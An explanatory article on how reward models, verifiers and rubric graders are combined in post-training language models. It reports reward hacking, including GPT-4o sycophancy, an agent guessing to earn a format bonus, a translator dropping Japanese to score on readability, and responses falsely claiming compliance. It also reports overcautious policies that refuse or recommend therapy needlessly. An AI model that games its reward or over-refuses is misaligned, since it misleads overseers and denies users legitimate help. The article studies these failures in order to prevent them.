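# Combining several reward models in the post-training of language models: weights, gates and reward hacking

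## Why post-training uses more than one reward

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into a usable assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. Developers usually want to rate several qualities, including helpfulness, correctness, safety, length and how well the answer follows instructions. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a 2025 account of how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT, describes reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". Developers have to combine those signals into one training signal, and the rule they use affects both what the model learns and what it can exploit.

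### From a prompt to an update

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to a curated set of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this training gives every token of every demonstration a weight of one. The model can copy the demonstrations, but nothing in the procedure marks an answer as bad.

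Reinforcement learning replaces the constant weight with a number that depends on how good the answer was. The software draws a prompt from a dataset. The policy, which is the usual term for the model in training, samples one or more responses. A scorer gives each response a number, and the update changes the network's parameters. In its simplest form the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

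where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that response. The term $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ likelier. $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the response scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size of $A$ sets how strongly.

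The update formula uses one advantage per response, or one per token in some variants. If ten scorers rate a response, training must combine their scores into a single number at some point before it updates the parameters.

### What a reward model's score means

For a sum in arithmetic, a program can compare the answer with the right one. No such check exists for a letter of condolence. There developers use a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. It learns from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either on a scale. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

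$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives A a 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choice. Here it is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if the judge preferred B, so improbable choices move the scores more.

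Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The result depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and two reward models need not share a zero point. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used the Bradley–Terry score directly as the training reward. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so except that earlier work had, and suspected that penalising bad answers more heavily might work better. The human comparisons behind this score were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who supplied them only about 63% of the time.

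### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of two algorithms for turning scores into updates that recur throughout the literature. It limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2, which removes any incentive to push the ratio further on the same batch of samples. To estimate the advantage, it uses a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the expected reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, pulled down by one task on which training made the robot far worse than random.

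For language models the value model is a burden. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it must make predictions at every token about a reward that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures each against the others:

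$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four responses to one prompt receive rewards of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Training makes the first response more likely, the middle two slightly less likely, and the last one less likely still. DeepSeek used groups of 64 responses.

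Because of the division, rewards of 0.409, 0.403, 0.403 and 0.401 give exactly the same four advantages, so a group of nearly identical answers can change the policy as much as a group with one good answer and three bad ones. If all four rewards are equal, the differences from the mean are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. When each $r_i$ is itself a sum of several scores, the advantages don't show which score made the difference. The section on adding scores covers this problem.

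### The penalty for drifting away

PPO's clip, which GRPO shares, limits one step at a time. Hundreds of small steps can still carry the policy a long way from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, into text that no longer reads like language but happens to score well. The usual remedy is a penalty on distance from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

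$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The training software estimates it from the policy's own responses by averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3, which lowers the reward by 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1. One that has become a million times as probable contributes 13.8 and lowers the reward by 1.38. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps out degenerate text because it grows without limit for outputs that have almost no probability under the reference model.

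The penalty's effect varies widely in practice. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed under 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also found that for much of training the reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

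*DeepSeekMath* keeps the KL term but subtracts it in the training objective instead of in the reward, so that the advantages reflect only the scores. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools in mathematics, drops the term and relies on a rule-based check of the answer. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that practice differs when rewards are verifiable. Presumably a program that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned score, so a policy trained on a learned score has to be kept closer to the reference model.

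### Helpful against harmless

Everything so far works with one scorer. The trouble starts with a request such as help in planning a bank robbery, which is one of Anthropic's own examples. Here are three possible answers, with invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A workable plan | 3 | −3 |
| "I can't answer that" | −2 | 3 |
| An explanation of whom the robbery would hurt, and an offer to talk through the money trouble behind it | 1 | 2 |

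Training on the first column alone produces the plan, and training on the second alone produces the refusal, which would also be useless to someone asking when the bank opens. Most people would want the third answer from an assistant, but it doesn't come first in either column. Bai and colleagues informally called a model that gives such answers a "hostage negotiator".

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) reported the first careful measurement of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and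 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two, keeping the total constant and varying the proportions in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance (50%) on the other, because the response that most helps the person asking is often the one that does the most harm.

Anthropic trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and it did well on both, so having two goals does not by itself mean developers need two reward models. Larger models handled the combination more easily. Raising the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). A large enough network can apparently distinguish the two kinds of request and score each accordingly.

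The difficulty returned during reinforcement learning. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who voiced any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Refusing is easy because the policy only has to recognise a suspicious prompt. Their data added to the problem, since crowdworkers had picked out the worse response in hostile conversations, so the reward model had no examples of a really good one. The researchers partly restored the balance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during training.

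The final models were both very helpful and much less harmful than models trained for helpfulness alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up later that year, also reports that the model trained for both was significantly more harmless than the helpful-only one. But the balance between the two aims depended on the data and the choice of prompts, so developers could not inspect it or set it directly. With separate scorers, they can write the trade-off down as a rule and change that rule without collecting new comparisons.

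A second reason to use more than one scorer, unrelated to conflict, is that human preferences do not reflect some qualities. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test case on how American presidential elections work, in which one answer apologised for not knowing and the other explained fluently but gave wrong numbers of electors. The reward model strongly favoured the fluent answer. More such comparisons might not have helped, since the crowdworkers were not checking facts and often preferred responses with links that did not work. A scorer that checks facts or runs code measures something that the preference score misses.

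Adding an aim need not make a reward model less accurate. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the training data, the reward model lost no accuracy on summaries or dialogue. They considered the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness fairly unusual.

### Reward hacking, and what several scores change

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its measured reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its training signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People like agreement and praise, and they give praise a thumbs-up whether or not it is deserved. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

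Bai and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one model while using the other only to check the scores. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent progress came from exploiting that model's flaws. Larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because models trained on two halves of one dataset can share the same blind spots. Reward models are also least accurate when comparing two good answers, and the policy produces more good answers as training proceeds.

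A second scorer can catch some of this, such as a false answer that the first scorer rates highly because it flatters the user. But each added scorer has its own flaws, and the policy can also exploit the rule that combines the scores. OpenAI treats the weight given to each reward as equal in importance to the choice of rewards, since together they shape the model's behaviour.

"Reward stack" is a convenient label for the scorers in one training run plus the rule that combines them. It is not an established term; research papers mostly use "multi-reward" or "multi-objective" reinforcement learning. Developers can add the scores, each with a weight, or multiply them, so that a zero on one score wipes out the other. They can choose the scorer by prompt, so that the harmlessness scorer judges a request for help with a bank robbery and the helpfulness scorer judges a question about opening hours.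 They can give one reward only when another has passed a threshold, or maximize helpfulness within a fixed limit on harm. They can also keep the rewards separate, either by using them in successive stages of training or by training specialist models and merging them afterwards.

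## The scorers and what each one measures

A rule for combining scores can only work with the numbers it receives, and the common scorers return quite different ones.

| Scorer | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | Prompt and response | A score with no upper or lower limit |
| Safety reward model or guard classifier | Prompt and response | A similar score, or a label such as "unsafe" |
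| Verifier | Response, plus a reference answer or a set of tests | Usually 1 or 0 |
| Rubric grader | Prompt, response and a written list of criteria | A mark for each criterion, or one overall mark |
| Simple terms | The length, layout or language of the response | A small bonus or penalty |

### Reward models for helpfulness and for safety

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra output layer, and its scores can have different zero points on different sets of prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran an open Skywork reward model over three public sets of human comparisons in *Rufus-Air*, their account of how a team at Amazon post-trained an open 106-billion-parameter model. The answers that people had rejected averaged 12.08 in one set, while the answers that people had preferred averaged −4.23 in another. Bradley–Terry training only compares answers to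 the same prompt, so it does not give the two sets a common zero point. GRPO can still use these scores because it also compares answers to the same prompt. A fixed rule such as "add a bonus if the score is above 5" would apply often on the first set and rarely on the second.

Length may explain some of the gap, since the rejected answers in the first set averaged 624 tokens and the preferred answers in the second only 79. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that preference-based reward models tend to pick up. Small changes of wording can also change the score a lot. In an example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), an earlier Skywork model gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two good sentences about a forest, both answering a request for a sentence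 containing the word "dense".

A safety reward model has the same design, but it learns from people's judgments of which answer was less harmful. A guard classifier labels text as safe or unsafe, sometimes with the category of harm. The label is easy to use in a rule, but it can't rank two safe answers, so a curt refusal and a considerate one get the same label. Written rules can also serve as a safety scorer, as in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which the next section covers.

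Safety scorers typically err by rewarding refusal even when a prompt is harmless. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured this with XSTest, a prompt set that includes harmless questions containing alarming words. Their reward models trained only on harmlessness comparisons favoured the right response on 98.7% of the prompts that called for a refusal, but on only 5.8% of those that called for an answer. For models trained only on helpfulness, the figures were 11.5% and 91.4%.

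### Can one reward model learn both?

Bai and colleagues found that a single large reward model could handle helpfulness and harmlessness together. Tanwar and Atanasova studied what goes wrong when a small reward model is trained to do both. They took six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, on its harmlessness comparisons, or on both. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and training data, which gave them 54 reward models.

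The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. Of the test items that at least one specialist judged correctly, the mixed model also judged 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure, which Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention, overstates the loss. When two specialists disagree about a pair of answers, one of them must be right, so the item counts as one the mixed model should also get right, even if the correct specialist simply favours every refusal. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the specialists disagreed about nearly everything, and the mixed model's retention of 68% was only slightly above its accuracy of 64%.

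Accuracy on held-out comparisons like those each model was trained on is easier to interpret. With the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, a family of small open models, the two specialists reached 70.3% and 70.6% and the mixed model 64.4%. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the specialists reached 74.5% and 73.8% and the mixed model 73.2%, so the gap almost disappeared. The three GPT-2 models in the study show no such trend with size, but the SmolLM2 results fit what Bai and colleagues found in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The conflict is probably much milder in reward models of the size that developers use, such as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that Amazon used.

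The more original part of the study examines the network's individual units, or neurons. For each specialist, the researchers picked out the 10% of neurons that were most active on its own kind of data. About half of the neurons in either specialist's set were in both, compared with 30% for a random choice. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

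To test whether helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the shared neurons or both need what those neurons hold, the researchers copied the neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. They recorded whether the two copies changed its results in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04, too close to zero to support much, and random neurons gave +0.09. The evidence for competition therefore comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

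The mixed model's scores were also closer to zero than a specialist's, even when it ranked two answers correctly. At any given weight, scores compressed in this way have less influence on a sum.

### Verifiers

A verifier scores a response using a comparison or a test instead of judgement. In Amazon's recipe, a program extracts the final answer to a maths problem, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the known answer. Logic puzzles come with Python programs that check the solution, and science questions use approximate text matching. For programming problems, the software runs the model's code in an isolated environment against up to 50 tests and gives a reward of 1 only if the code passes all of them.

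Such scores are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they measure very little. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, points out that a correct answer earns 1 whether the reasoning was sound or lucky. Mistakes in a verifier's reference answers or tests can also make it penalise correct responses. The Amazon team guarded against this by dropping each maths, science, puzzle or programming problem that a strong outside model, GPT-OSS-120B, never solved. This removes broken problems, but also some valid ones that are very hard.

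Verification is less exact when correct answers can take many forms. For questions that require web searches, Amazon's team had a language model compare the final answer with the known one and give a mark between 0 and 1. The model did not always give the same answer the same mark. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make these small differences count as much as a real success, so the team left that step out. In a paired test, the run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, with 55.8 to 64.8 on held-out questions against 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

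### Simple terms for length, format and language

Responses tend to grow during reinforcement learning, often without getting better, so many combined rewards include a length penalty. Chang and colleagues tied theirs to the shortest correct response in the group. If that response has 2,000 tokens, responses up to that length receive no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises linearly to a cap at the maximum length. Unlike a fixed limit, this threshold adapts to the difficulty of the problem. But the penalty depends only on token count, so it treats necessary steps the same as padding.

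Format terms reward things like putting the final answer in a box, where the verifier can find it. At one point the reward for Amazon's search agent included a bonus for producing a boxed answer, but the team removed it after the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching. The team added no format term in the programming stage because 98–100% of responses already had the right layout when training began.

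A reward term for language might measure the share of words in the user's language, or only check that the response is in that language. In one example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. A code check gave full marks to a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments, while a language model grading the same response against the written criteria gave it 0.

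### Scoring one instruction with code and a rubric

Instruction following needs at least two scorers, because one request often mixes requirements that a program can check by counting with others that a person or language model must judge. For example, a landlord might ask for a letter to a tenant whose rent will rise by £40 on 1 March. The letter must be under 200 words, give the date exactly once, apologise, and not offer a discount. A program can detect that a 212-word letter is too long, but a person or language model must judge whether a hint that the landlord might lower the rent later counts as offering a discount.

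| Requirement | Scorer | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | Code | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| "1 March" appears exactly once | Code | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Apologises for the rise | Rubric grader | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers no discount | Rubric grader | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The weights come from Gunjal and colleagues, who sort criteria into essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfalls to avoid (0.9). Their reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

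$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Letter A gets 2.7/3.6, or 0.75, and letter B gets 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. Training would slightly favour letter A, which hints at a discount the landlord never agreed to.

Code checks are exact but literal. A letter announcing the rise for 21 March contains "1 March" once, so a careless check would pass it. The rubric grader can interpret dates, but it must judge whether a vague hint amounts to an offer, and its judgment may vary between runs. Graders are also unreliable for word counts and similar properties, so in the checklist study a model writes a checking program whenever it is confident that code can settle the requirement exactly.

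Amazon's team used a stricter rule than the weighted share. A response earned a reward only if it met every requirement, so both letters would get nothing. The team wrote 14,000 prompts with two to six countable constraints each, and a Python check for every constraint. Another 13,000 examples were conversations in which a language model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by changing earlier instructions or adding distractions. Where code couldn't check a requirement, a rubric grader answered questions such as whether a menu avoided shellfish after the user mentioned an allergy several turns earlier.

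With an all-or-nothing reward, every response in a GRPO group can easily score zero on a hard prompt, which leaves nothing to learn from. The team therefore dropped prompts that a stronger model failed all four times, and prompts that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time. After this stage, the model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, which tests kinds of constraint not covered in the training data, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations.

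The choice of criteria also affected how the policy wrote. When the team added desirable but optional criteria, bringing the total to about ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that touched on as many criteria as possible. With only the necessary requirements, its answers became shorter during training.

### Why a general reward model does badly here

Chang and colleagues used Skywork, a general reward model, to score responses in their last training stage. They found that it could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints, so they left instruction-following prompts out of the stage. When they tried HelpSteer3, a public dataset that contains many complex instructions, the reward rose slowly while instruction following and scientific reasoning got worse. They give no figures for these trials. The final run used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's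 helpfulness and harmlessness data. The trained model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, while its IFBench score rose only from 80.0 to 80.7.

One likely explanation is that a preference score compresses many qualities into one number. A letter of 198 words seems about as good as one of 212, and people comparing the two may not count the words. Their choices therefore give a reward model little signal for learning to count them.

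The checklist study compared scorers under nearly equal conditions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each of many thousands of real user prompts. A scorer chose the better answer, and the model then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The runs differed only in the scorer and the selection of pairs, since each run kept the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in its scorer's ratings. For the checklist runs, a larger Qwen model wrote a list of yes/no requirements for each prompt and scored each answer on each requirement from 0 to 100, with code checks where possible.

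| Scorer | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The IFEval and FollowBench columns show how often an answer met all of its constraints, and the InFoBench column shows the share of requirements met. The last two columns are win rates in general conversation. Both reward models made the policy worse on IFEval and FollowBench. The checklist raised the FollowBench score by 3.9 points and the IFEval score by 2.3 points under lenient marking, but did not change the IFEval score under strict marking. The Skywork model won clearly on AlpacaEval. The paper's title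 claims more than these results support, since a reward model is still the better scorer for at least some of what people like in a conversation.

The row without a checklist uses the same 72-billion-parameter judge with almost the same instructions, yet training with it gave worse results on InFoBench and AlpacaEval than training with the reward models. The improvement came from breaking the request into separate questions. Combining the code checks with the judge also worked better than using either alone. The FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 73.8 without the code checks and to 73.6 without the judge.

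Checklists also have weaknesses. On RewardBench, a test of how well scorers predict which answer is better, the checklist scores were right on 71.4% of safety items, against 93.0% for Skywork. A list extracted from the request presumably includes whatever the user asked for, even if it is harmful. In early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly and without excess. Grading is also slow, because the judge gave 25 marks for each requirement and the software averaged them. That took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Using five marks reduced the time to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

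### Rubrics where nothing is countable

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests the approach on medical questions, where hardly any requirement can be checked by counting. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. In one comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the training reward came from a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Training with a rubric that a language model wrote from the reference answer gave 35.9%, and training with a rubric written by people gave 34.8%.

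Much of the improvement therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer partly does without a rubric. A rubric written without a reference answer scored 32.0%, hardly better than the reference answer alone. HealthBench also marks answers against rubrics, which may favour models trained the same way. But the rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 judge by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The comparison includes no trained reward model.

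Having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark produced better results than a weighted sum of the criteria. With a single mark, however, developers can't see which criterion a response failed, or change one weight and know the effect. Criteria written for the individual question did better than a fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise".

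### Kimi K2 as a full stack

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used nearly all of these scorers to train Kimi K2 in 2025. In announcing the model, the team behind Kimi described the main difficulty as applying reinforcement learning to tasks with verifiable rewards and to tasks without them. K2's training matched scorers to tasks:

| Task | Scorer |
|---|---|
| Maths, science and logic | Comparison with known answers |
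| Programming | Unit tests, run in isolated environments |
| Countable instructions | Code |
| Other instructions | A language model as judge, plus a check for false claims of compliance |
| Staying faithful to sources | A judge that flags factual sentences without support in the context |
| Safety | A judge that marks each attempted attack as a success or a failure |
| Creative writing and open questions | K2 itself, comparing pairs of its own responses against rubrics |

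The check for false claims is meant to catch responses that claim to meet a requirement but don't. If the landlord's letter ends with "This letter contains no offer of a discount", a grader that doesn't check the rest of the letter carefully may take the sentence as proof. Moonshot added a separate layer to catch such statements. *OPD Before RL* (2026) builds a similar test into the grader's instructions. For each criterion, the grader judges whether an ordinary grader would mark it as met, and whether the response would still meet it without the sentences that only assert quality or list what an answer should contain.

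For open-ended tasks, the rubrics cover the general values Moonshot wants in its assistant, rules against known forms of reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request. K2 can balance most criteria by its own judgement instead of adding up fixed weights, so no formula shows how it trades them off. A model that grades itself could also drift towards the kind of response it already tends to write. To guard against this, Moonshot kept retraining the grader on responses from tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that accuracy there would carry over to tasks without them. Moonshot also set a token budget for each type of task and penalised responses that exceeded it. It did not publish results with individual parts removed, so K2 shows that this combination can train a strong model but not how much each scorer contributed.

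*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on the next version, extends the stack to images. Moonshot now organises training by ability, such as reasoning or coding, and each area includes text and image tasks. A generative reward model, which is a language model that acts as the judge, handles both kinds of input.

The same report adds a reward for a new skill, splitting a job among several copies of the model that work in parallel:

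$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the final result. When trained on that term alone, the coordinating model tended to fall back on doing everything in sequence with a single agent, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for starting helpers. Because the model could get this reward by starting helpers with nothing useful to do, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the helpers complete. Moonshot lowers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

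## Adding scores together: weights, scales and normalisation

The simplest way to combine scores is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Equal weights rarely give every quality equal influence, because training depends on how scores differ between responses, and some scorers produce much larger differences than others.

### Why the spread of a score matters

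Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score to a rubric score, each with a weight of 1. Across responses to the same prompt, the helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and the rubric scores 0.2. If the two are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, 4 + 0.04, so helpfulness contributes 100 times as much variance as the rubric. A response one standard deviation above average on the rubric gains 0.2 points, which another response can match by scoring a tenth of a standard deviation above average on helpfulness. The rubric would need a weight of 10 to have the same influence as helpfulness.

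GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, which scales every component equally and so leaves the imbalance in place. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that, for independent rewards in large groups, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In the example, this correlation is 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for the rubric.

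They also trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It rewrote one sentence about technology in simpler English instead of translating it, and the result scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, the model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

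A score's spread also changes during training. A verifier that gives a score of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half of the responses are correct, 0.14 when 98% are correct and 0 when all are correct. The verifier's influence therefore shrinks as the policy improves, even though its weight stays the same.

Weights are even harder to interpret when rewards rise and fall together, because the variance of a sum includes their covariances. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write code with seven rewards, including 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program can't pass every test without also earning the other three. Replacing a program that has a syntax error with one that passes every test therefore adds 0.95 to the reward, although the nominal weight on correctness is 0.60.

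Conflicting rewards cause a different problem. If one response scores 1.00 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 and 0.99, the totals are 1.00 and 0.99. As the first section showed, GRPO gives this small difference as much effect as a large one. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that this can turn noise into large updates.

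### Setting weights by hand

Many developers simply choose the weights, as Hu and colleagues did for their seven rewards. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a similar choice for a recent NVIDIA model. In a run that trained the model to follow constraints, a response that scored no better than its group's average could lose at most 0.25 of reward for length, which limited how far length could move the total. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and reached its maximum after another 16,384.

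Finding good weights by trial takes a lot of compute because each new setting needs its own training run. *PoEM* (2026) instead predicts how a model trained on a weighted sum of rewards would behave, by combining the output probabilities of several models, each trained on a different reward. When the sum contains only rewards used to train those models, the prediction recovers most of the gain in reward that training on the sum would bring.

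The best weight may also change during training. Moonshot lowered two of Kimi K2.5's reward weights to zero as training progressed, and *SAW* (2026) adjusts weights automatically according to the stage of training. On a tool-calling task, the model learned the required format sooner with SAW, but the final rewards were about the same as without it. The gains were larger for summarising Reddit posts, where the rewards did not level off.

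### Fitting weights to a ranking

A developer may not know the right weight for an apology but can usually say which of two refusals is better. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used such rankings to calculate the weights. They worked at OpenAI and began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, with no unsafe requests in its data. They then added safety terms to its score:

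$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. The researchers found that language models judge such statements more accurately than overall compliance with a long policy. The other $\phi_i$ combine these probabilities into broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

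A written policy determines the ranking. If a user asks for malware, the best response briefly apologises and declines. A refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and working malware ranks last. The policy calls for a more sympathetic refusal when a user expresses a wish to self-harm, and for an answer when the question is harmless.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimised a hinge loss over pairs in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$:

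$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives the malware 2.0 and the polite refusal 0.5. Without safety terms the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the weights must make the safety terms favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points to bring the loss to zero. Fitting the weights this way automatically accounts for the reward model's scale, but it also ties the weights to that model, so a developer who replaces the reward model should fit them again.

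There are only about 20 weights to fit for each category of request, so fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. People labelled only 518 responses, which were used to refine the grader's instructions. However, the grader must be good. The largest one judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%.

The researchers compared the result with a model trained on helpfulness data alone and with one whose reward model also learned from human safety ratings:

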